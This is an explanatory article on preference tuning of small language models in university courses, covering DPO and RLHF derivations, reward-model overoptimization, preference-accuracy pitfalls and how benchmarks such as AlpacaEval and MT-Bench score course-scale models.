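# Evaluating preference-tuned models from university courses with production evaluation suites

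## What students train and how courses ask them to test it

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training. A developer takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model, and adjusts the model to make responses like the better ones more likely. Companies use it to turn a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. University courses now assign it as an exercise, using models with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which are small enough to tune on a student budget.

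The student must then show that the training worked, which is difficult because most prompts have no single correct answer and the easiest score to obtain is often the one that the training optimized. Courses accept very different kinds of evidence, from a sentiment score on film reviews to benchmarks that developers of open models also use.

### From a base model to a preference-tuned model

Students start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to reproduce the responses by maximising the sum of log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over each response's tokens, where π is the probability the model gives to token yₜ after the prompt x and the earlier tokens. Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the 2025 project handout for the reinforcement-learning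 course CS224R, describes this as the pre-training objective, except that the loss excludes prompt tokens. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, SFT remains a necessary foundation, and the later stage adds feedback on whole responses and on the contrast between them.

Learning from pairs requires a link between "better" and a number. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

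p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

- x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it.
- p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a number for the quality of response y to prompt x.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability.

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Adding the same constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the preference pairs alone cannot determine how rewards for different prompts compare.

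One route from here uses a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs r. The student trains it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then looks for a language model that does well on the KL-penalised objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

- E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the model in training generates.
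- π is the model in training.
- π₀ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT model.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree.
- β sets the weight of the penalty.

Without the penalty, training can drift towards odd responses that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes. The algorithm samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. CS224R uses a variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others.

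Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), an optional exercise for a course on building language models, sets out the derivation. For a given reward, the model π* that maximises the penalised objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

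where Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of π* leaves a loss that a student can compute directly from a preference pair:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

- L is the loss for one pair, which training reduces.
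- y⁺ and y⁻ are again the preferred and the rejected response.
- π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference policy.
- β is the same weight as before; the CS336 staff suggest starting at 0.1.

Before the first update the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the loss falls to 0.31 with β at 0.1. The loss falls to the same value if the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 5 and that of the rejected response drops by 15, so a falling loss does not mean that the preferred responses have become more likely. DPO also does not require the model to generate anything during training. The training curve therefore provides no direct evidence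 of what the model writes, and the student has to sample responses and test them separately.

### Four set-ups

In the smallest of the common exercises, students tune GPT-2, a model of about 0.1 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, to write positive film reviews. The blogger djdumpling describes this exercise in full, in an account inspired by the ARENA 3.0 training programme for alignment researchers. Tsvilodub sets a similar exercise as homework, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, includes another. Larger exercises include the CS336 supplement, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model, and the default final project of Ohio State's CSE 5525 (2026), which uses a smaller model but takes its data and tests from a published recipe.

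| Set-up | Model | Training data | Compute | Prescribed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 film reviews, as in djdumpling | GPT-2, about 0.1B | The model's own continuations of a review prompt, with a classifier's score as reward | Donated GPU credits | The classifier's probability of positive sentiment, plus a reading of samples |
| Stanford CS224R, spring 2025 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | SmolTalk for SFT; UltraFeedback for preferences | 100 dollars of credit, or over 200 GPU hours | Win rate against Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, with the Nemotron 70B reward model as scorer; 60% expected |
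| Stanford CS336 supplement, spring 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraChat and safety examples for SFT; Anthropic's HH for preferences | 24 hours on an H100 GPU for SFT; two GPUs suggested for DPO | MMLU, GSM8K, AlpacaEval and SimpleSafetyTests, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge for the last two |
| CSE 5525, spring 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | Tülu 3/OLMo 2 mixture for SFT; OLMo 2 1B mixture for preferences | 250 dollars of training credit | IFEval, Tülu 3 safety data, GSM8K and MBPP |

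Unlike the other exercises, the GPT-2 exercise contains no preference pairs. The model continues a prompt such as "This movie was really", and a small classifier trained on IMDb film reviews estimates the probability that the result is positive. That probability is the reward, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original GPT-2. The exercise then uses the same probability to test the model. Students can quickly see whether the training loop runs, but the score is a toy metric because it is so closely tied to the training signal, and it needs to be treated separately.

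CS224R uses real preference data and a scorer that the student has not trained. Students must start from the base version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and are penalized for starting from the Instruct version, which Alibaba has already tuned. Stanford expects DPO and RLOO each to reach a win rate of 60% and to beat the SFT model they started from. The official score comes from a leaderboard with hidden prompts and a limited number of submissions, which makes it harder to pass by trying many versions and keeping the luckiest. In the project's second task, Countdown, the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. A program checks the format and the arithmetic, and the expected score is 0.3.

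By spring 2026, CS224R's emphasis had moved to Countdown. The course page, Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says only that the staff have adjusted the default project since 2025 and that SFT results are now due with the proposal. Student papers give more detail. Li's *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown* describes the default pipeline as SFT, then IPO (identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO), then RLOO. Kaushik and Goyal (2026) implement the same stages on the same Qwen model in *Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models on Countdown*. The default projects in Stanford's list of 2026 titles, *cs224r final projects*, deal mostly with Countdown, RLOO and mathematical reasoning. One student's model card, *cs224r-default-project-rloo* (ba144220, 2026), describes a rule-based verifier that gives 1.0 for a correct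 equation.

A verifier of this kind removes most of the doubt about the scorer. This is useful because preference training can make answers longer, more deferential or more list-like without making them more correct, according to Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Archit Sharma. According to the same notes, however, tone, judgment and the quality of open-ended writing have no such check. A 2026 student can therefore be more confident about whether the model has improved at arithmetic puzzles, but not about the general helpfulness that the 2025 project tried to measure.

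### Win rate and its standard error

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a scorer prefers the trained model's response to a comparison model's. In the 2025 edition of CS224R, students collect prompts, sample a response to each from the trained model and from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, and score both responses with Nvidia's Nemotron 70B reward model. The response with the higher score counts as preferred.

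Scores are compared prompt by prompt because of the constants described above. Stanford warns that Nemotron's scores rank responses to the same prompt but are of little use for comparing responses across prompts, so a plain average would mix quality with each prompt's offset. To meet the 60% target, the student's model must score higher on three prompts in five than a model of the same size that Alibaba tuned. The comparison favours the student, whose model is trained on UltraFeedback and then tested on similar prompts.

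A win rate from a limited number of prompts is an estimate. If the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, its standard error is

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the win rate as a fraction and n the number of prompts. Take a student whose model wins on 120 of 200 prompts. Then p is 0.60, and the standard error is sqrt(0.60 × 0.40/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 53% to 67%. The model has probably beaten the comparison model, but the student cannot tell from this whether its true win rate meets the 60% target. With 1,000 prompts the standard error would be 1.5 points. Halving the error always takes four times as many prompts.

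The CS224R handout lets students choose the number of prompts. It also points to a hosted copy of Nemotron with 100,000 free calls, enough to score two responses to each of 50,000 prompts, so the cost of scoring doesn't justify a small test set. More prompts reduce only the error from prompt sampling, which is all the formula covers. If the scorer favors long answers, a larger n gives a more precise estimate of a biased quantity. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs.

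### From one score to several

In the broader comparison in the CS336 supplement, students evaluate Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model before any tuning, after SFT and after DPO. MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with school word problems. AlpacaEval provides a win rate on general instructions, here against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and SimpleSafetyTests consists of harmful requests. This win rate isn't comparable to the 60% in CS224R, because GPT-4 Turbo is a far stronger opponent than a model with half a billion parameters.

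Stanford includes the knowledge test MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K after DPO to check for the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that researchers have often seen in preference-tuned models. Gains on AlpacaEval and SimpleSafetyTests are expected because the HH pairs directly demonstrate helpful answers and refusals. The staff set no pass mark, but they ask students to read ten failures from each benchmark for the base and SFT models and, where a judge did the scoring, to note any disagreement with it. They call the safety judge an imperfect proxy for human reviewers, chosen partly to spare people from reading disturbing material.

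This breadth costs more because running the 70-billion-parameter judge takes two GPUs with more than 80 GB of memory each, about as much hardware as the DPO run itself. Stanford's page for the 2026 edition of CS336 lists on-demand prices of roughly 5 to 7.50 dollars an hour for a B200, a newer GPU than the H100. At those rates, 24 hours on one B200 would cost 120 to 180 dollars. As in the previous year, students in the 2026 edition train models to solve mathematical problems in the required assignment, and DPO appears in an optional second part. That part was released on 20 May under the heading of safety alignment.

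CSE 5525 requires students to compare SFT with DPO on all four of its evaluation sets. Students train through Tinker, a remote service from Thinking Machines Lab, which updates small added matrices (low-rank adapters) and leaves the original weights unchanged. The evaluation sets include IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, and MBPP, which tests short programs. Students receive a failing grade if they train on test prompts or use the test labels to choose settings. The project also asks for an analysis of lost factuality and diversity, for which the four scores are not enough because none of the sets measures either directly.

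The tests in CSE 5525 run through OLMES, evaluation software from the Allen Institute for AI, and are close to what developers use in practice. A production suite is the fixed set of benchmarks that developers of an open post-training recipe use to choose and report their models. They may have many candidates, trained on different data or with different settings, and need to know which to release and what each change made worse. The suite therefore has to cover several abilities and keep details such as prompts and answer-extraction rules constant. According to Stanford's CS336 supplement, a model answering an MMLU question in free form may give the letter of the right answer, its text or a paraphrase. A program that looks only for the letter will mark the other two as wrong, so SFT could raise the score just by teaching the model to give the letter. Fixed prompts and extraction rules make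 such effects the same for every model that shares the format, but do not remove them.

A student usually wants to know whether one DPO run improved on one SFT model, which is a narrower question than the developers of a recipe have. A production suite can help answer it if the small model scores far enough above the minimum score for a difference to appear, and if that difference is large relative to its standard error.

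## Sentiment scores, held-out reward and preference accuracy

A model that scores close to the minimum on every test in a production suite can still show clear progress on a toy metric. The sentiment score is a classifier's rating of the model's generated text. Held-out reward is a reward model's average score for responses to prompts outside the training set. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, and measuring it requires no generation. These metrics take little compute. They follow the training objective closely, so they respond early in a run but can also keep improving after the responses have started to get worse.

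### The film-review exercise step by step

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* gives the exercise as working code. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program takes the first two to seven tokens of a real IMDb review as the prompt.
2. GPT-2, after one pass of ordinary training on IMDb reviews, continues the prompt for 4 to 15 tokens.
3. A small classifier reads the prompt and continuation together and outputs a logit, a raw score before conversion to a probability, for positive sentiment. "This movie was really good!!" scores 2.56, and the same sentence with "bad" scores −2.73.
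4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the model, makes the better-scoring continuations more likely, subject to the usual KL penalty.

The run covers about 20,000 continuations and takes two hours on one V100, an older data-centre GPU. On 16 prompts from the training set, the mean score rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The sample is tiny and not held out, but the change is large enough to show that the training loop works.

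The exercise is a sound test of the code because the task is defined as raising the classifier's score, so it doesn't matter whether the classifier is right about films. A student can plot average reward against KL divergence from the reference policy and compare the result with a known optimum. For a given β, the best possible model multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of the best reward at each KL, without any training.

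Suppose the reference policy writes positive continuations half the time, and the reward is 1 for a positive continuation and 0 for a negative one. With β at 0.5, the optimal model is positive 88% of the time, at a KL of 0.33. A model that is always positive needs a KL of no more than 0.69. If a run reaches a reward of 0.9 at a KL of 20, the policy has changed in many ways unrelated to sentiment, and the student should look for a fault in the penalty or the update.

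Reward alone is not enough to detect nonsensical output. In one of djdumpling's failed runs, the classifier gave 0.95 to a continuation that repeated "good", "one" and "to" in varying order, and 0.89 to a string of "BAD", "Kyle" and "loved". The reference policy gave these texts log-probabilities of about −112 and −216, so logging that number alongside the reward exposes the problem. djdumpling traced the failure to the method for crediting individual tokens, which amplified the reward signal and made training unstable, and replaced it with a simpler one. The nonsense counted as a success under the exercise's definition, so the classifier is useful for testing an optimiser but is no substitute for reading the output.

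Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the task this way when they introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained GPT-2-large, a bigger version of the model, on IMDb reviews and used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of its continuations. They then made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and measured average reward and KL on test prompts every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier's true scores and DPO used only the labeled pairs.

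That result is now mainly of historical interest. It was good evidence that DPO could optimise the penalised objective efficiently, but it depended on how well the PPO runs were tuned, and the task had a known reward. For summarisation and dialogue, which had no known reward, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge win rates instead. In summarisation, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 57%, a much narrower gap than a student might expect from the sentiment curves.

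### When a learned model supplies the reward

In most preference tuning, the reward comes from a model trained on a finite set of comparisons to imitate human choices. Measuring reward on held-out prompts protects against memorised answers, but the reward model makes the same kinds of mistake on new prompts, and the tuned model may have learned to exploit those mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n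 sampling, and scored its responses with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Two formulas described the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

- R is the average gold score, with the initial model's average set to zero.
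- d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model.
- α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first.
- β describes how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. It is a fitted constant, unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.

Setting the derivative of the best-of-n formula to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 and returns to zero when KL reaches 25. A student who watched only the proxy score would not see the peak or the return to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with n up to 60,000.

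Random error in the reward model does not fully explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never drop. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimisation will push the model to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better.

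Several of their findings bear on a student's choice of reward model and settings:

- **Reward model size.** Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size grew.
- **Preference data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data brought no gain in gold score over one pass, while four times as much data brought a substantial gain.
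- **Size of the language model.** Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger model simply had less to gain.
- **KL penalty.** The penalty acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score available at a given KL, although this result may depend on the training settings.

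The comparison covered only two sizes of language model, both larger than those in many course projects. It also used a gold model in place of human judgment, so it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. The experiment may even understate the problem, because reward models tend to share errors. A common remedy is to compute held-out reward with a second reward model that was not used in training, but this helps only where the two models make different mistakes.

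*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends this work using models that students can now run. It uses a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trains proxies from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the proxies' peak gold scores grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons raises the peak more than going from 150,000 to 300,000.

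They also derived an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses.
- K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy.
- p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy does not raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. If p were 0.01, 10,000 comparisons would support a KL of about 5.3. Nobody can measure p for a real data set, so a student cannot use the formula to choose a setting, but it explains why a run on a small preference set should be short or strongly penalised. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and the reweighting described above for the sentiment exercise. They did not train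 a language model against their proxies, so their study supports the general pattern but does not repeat the reinforcement-learning half of the 2022 experiment.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with DPO and related methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit between KL and win rate. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not eliminate the decline. Models with fewer parameters or a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length, which is a particular concern for course-scale models.

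### The implicit reward margin

Since DPO trains no reward model, training software reports a reward computed from the language model itself:

r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

m = r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)

- r̂ is the implicit reward: how much more likely the response has become since the start of training, on a log scale multiplied by DPO's β.
- m is the implicit reward margin between the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

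The DPO loss is −log σ(m), so it always falls as the margin m grows. Preference accuracy based on the implicit reward is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call this reward accuracy and distinguish it from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability outright. The two can differ because the reference policy may have strongly favoured the rejected response.

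The following example tracks one pair through a run with β at 0.1. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Checkpoint | log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | Margin | Loss | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.69 | Tie | Wrong |
| Middle | −41 | −38 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Right | Wrong |
| Late | −44 | −50 | 1.1 | 0.29 | Right | Right |

The margin grows and the loss falls from row to row, and by the last row the pair is correct under both accuracy measures. But both responses have become less likely, and the preferred one has only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of its initial probability. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. Those may be better or worse than the preferred response, and the margin and accuracy can't be used to tell which.

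Reward accuracy is also easy to raise. All margins are zero before the first update, and the metric depends only on their sign, so a tiny change in the weights can bring many pairs above zero while the model's responses stay practically the same. The size of the margin is more informative, but it scales with β, so margins are not comparable between runs that used different values of β.

Ranking accuracy is much harder to change. Chen and colleagues proved that a pair is ranked correctly only when its loss is at or below −log σ(βc), where c is the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. In the table, c is 5, so the threshold is 0.47, which falls between the losses in the middle and late rows. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

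Their experiments support this. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH pairs, using three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they report in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Published models did no better. For example, Zephyr 7B DPO ranked only 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set, or 54% after adjustment for response length. Longer responses have lower total probability because each token multiplies it by a factor below one, and preferred responses are often longer. A raw ranking accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't prove that training failed.

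### Preference accuracy and win rate

Preference accuracy is measured on existing responses, but users see only what the model generates. Chen and colleagues compared preference accuracy with win rate during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B. They sampled 500 responses to training prompts at different checkpoints and calculated win rates with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Both measures rose together while the model's weights remained close to their starting point. Later, win rate fell while preference accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. A student who chose the checkpoint with the lowest test loss would therefore have missed one with a higher win rate.

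The comparison used one data set and one judge, and Chen and colleagues studied ranking accuracy, whereas training logs usually show reward accuracy. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general reason for the divergence. DPO takes its loss from a fixed collection of pairs, which says nothing about how often the model now produces those responses or any others. A case with three possible responses shows what can happen:

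| Response | Role in the data | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best | Preferred | 40% | 20% |
| B, the middle one | Rejected | 40% | 5% |
| C, the worst | Absent | 20% | 75% |

A and B were equally likely before training, and A is now four times as likely as B. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63, and preference accuracy on this pair is 100%. But the model now writes the worst response three times out of four. If a better response always wins and identical responses count as half a win, the model's win rate against the reference policy is 25.5%, down from 50% before training, when the two were identical.

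A student could detect the growth of C with fresh pairs from the current model, but Zhang and Ranganath show that even on those pairs a lower DPO loss can go with a lower win rate, because the loss is a different function of the preferences. They also prove that, among evaluations based on preference data alone, only a form of win rate respects both which responses people prefer and how often the model produces them. This proof does not make a win rate from an unreliable judge trustworthy, and a student who also cares about arithmetic or factual accuracy needs other tests.

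Training scores can sometimes indicate win rate, however. Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia 2.8B with several reinforcement-learning objectives that target win rate directly and score the model's own samples. On the HH data, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Across all these runs, lower training loss tended to go with higher win rates, while the strength of the KL penalty showed no clear relation to them. How well the optimisation had worked mattered more than which of these objectives the run used. But the same model supplied both the preference labels and the win rates, so these runs avoided any mismatch between the preferences used in training and those used in evaluation.

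### Finding faults during a run

Toy metrics are most useful for checking the implementation and the progress of optimisation. If the sentiment score rises close to the best achievable at its KL, sampling, scoring and updating work together. In a DPO run, a growing margin on held-out pairs shows that the optimiser has reduced the loss beyond the training pairs. A loss that stays at 0.69 suggests that the weights are not changing, or that the code is mistakenly updating the reference policy with the model.

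Some faults do not show up in these numbers. If a script swaps the preferred and rejected responses in both the training and held-out files, the loss still falls and preference accuracy still rises, because the model is correctly learning the reversed preference. The film-review task reveals this error immediately because the classifier's score for newly generated text falls. This makes DPO on classifier-labelled reviews worth running before using GPU time on a general preference set.

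A perfect score on a handful of held-out pairs is weak evidence, because a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly in the long run has a 26% chance of ranking six out of six correctly. With 500 pairs, the standard error at 80% is 1.8 percentage points. High accuracy on the training pairs with held-out accuracy near 50% suggests that the model has memorised the training pairs.

A student can detect collapse early by logging the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately and sampling from the same few prompts at each checkpoint. A steep fall in both log-probabilities shows that the model is moving towards responses outside the data, and the samples show what those responses are. Repeated phrases, steadily growing length or very low probability under the reference policy are reasons to stop training, whatever the reward. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among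 DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss, which requires saving several checkpoints during the run and paying for a judge to compare their responses.

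## How AlpacaEval and MT-Bench score a small model

To choose checkpoints by win rate, a student needs prompts, a model to compare against and a way to score responses. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two benchmarks from 2023, use a language model as the judge instead of human raters. AlpacaEval's judge compares each response with one from a fixed model, while MT-Bench's judge grades each response on its own. Their developers tested the benchmarks mainly on assistants far stronger than a course model, so scores near the bottom of the scale should be interpreted with care.

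### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, one of which is a question about famous actors who started out on Broadway. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, and PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the documentation of the benchmark's software, describe what happens to each prompt:

1. The trained model writes a response.
2. The software looks up the response that GPT-4 Turbo, the comparison model, gave to the same prompt.
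3. It puts the two responses in random order and sends them to the judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo.
4. The judge outputs a single token that names the better response. The software reads the probability behind that token, so it may record a preference of 0.04 for the trained model instead of a plain loss. Identical responses count as 0.5.
5. The software averages the 805 preferences and multiplies by 100.

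An AlpacaEval run costs less than 10 dollars. The win rate is an average of probabilities, so 3% can come from 24 clear wins or from small probabilities across hundreds of prompts. Some of the prompts come from Anthropic's HH data, which CS336 students also use for DPO, so a student should check that no test prompt appears in the training file.

The judge tends to favour long responses. When Dubois and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it was 64.3%. They therefore fitted a regression that separates the effect of length from the rest. With a fixed comparison model it simplifies to

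q = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψγₓ)

- q is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response to prompt x, and σ is again the logistic function.
- θ is the overall gap between the trained model and the comparison model. It is negative for a weaker model.
- Δ is the length of the trained model's response minus that of the comparison model's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less.
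- φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models.
- γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x, and ψ describes how strongly difficulty affects this model's chances.

The difficulties γₓ come from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. The software then fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so a new entry does not change anyone else's score. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term:

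length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ(θ + ψγₓ)

Suppose θ is −3, φ is 1, the prompt term is zero, and the model's responses are one standard deviation shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The predicted win rate is then 2.3%, and the length-controlled win rate is 4.7%. Length control raised the win rate of Alpaca 7B, an early open assistant, by a similar amount, from 2.6% to 5.9%.

Setting the length difference to zero estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's responses if they were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and their quality stayed the same. The estimate depends on the regression because the responses themselves aren't lengthened. If a small model nearly always writes far less than GPT-4 Turbo, the data contain almost no pairs of similar length, and the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from that of poor quality.

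Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on φ that attributes doubtful cases to quality before length. They tested it by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only good responses about as long as the comparison model's. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. A student whose model often stops too early could see a milder version of this inflation, so it is sensible to report the raw rate, the corrected rate and the average response length together. Stanford requires both rates in the CS336 supplement.

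### Two turns and a grade in MT-Bench

MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one question, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 explains its assessment of each answer and then grades it from 1 to 10. When it grades the second answer, it sees the whole conversation. The final score is the average of all 160 grades.

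Zheng and colleagues found that judges are weak at marking mathematics, reasoning and coding. For questions in these three categories, the judge therefore receives a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote beforehand, without seeing the model's answer. In a test on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. *No Free Labels* (2025) takes up the finding about weak marking in a study of reference answers.

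The original scores show which changes the benchmark can detect:

| Model | Training after the base model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.4 million tokens of instructions | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.4 million tokens of instructions | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna 7B, selected data | 4.8 million tokens of conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
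| Vicuna 7B, all data | 370 million tokens of conversations | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 86.4 | 8.99 |

SFT raised the grade by two to three points. Nearly doubling the model's size made no visible difference to the grade, although it raised the MMLU knowledge score by 8 to 12 points. Using 77 times as much conversation data made no visible difference either. About 3,000 good conversations were enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 grades well. A student will therefore probably see a clear jump from the base model to the SFT model, but this mostly shows that the model has learned to answer like an assistant.

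DPO on top of SFT usually has a smaller effect, and MT-Bench's 80 questions give little precision. If the average grade per question had a standard deviation of 2.5 (an illustrative value), the standard error of the score would be 0.28, so a gain of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

### What the validation covered

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna 13B, Alpaca 13B and LLaMA 13B. On first turns, excluding ties, GPT-4's choice between two answers matched a human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's single grades, converted into choices, also matched human votes 85% of the time without ties. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was much better and about 70% when the two were close in quality.

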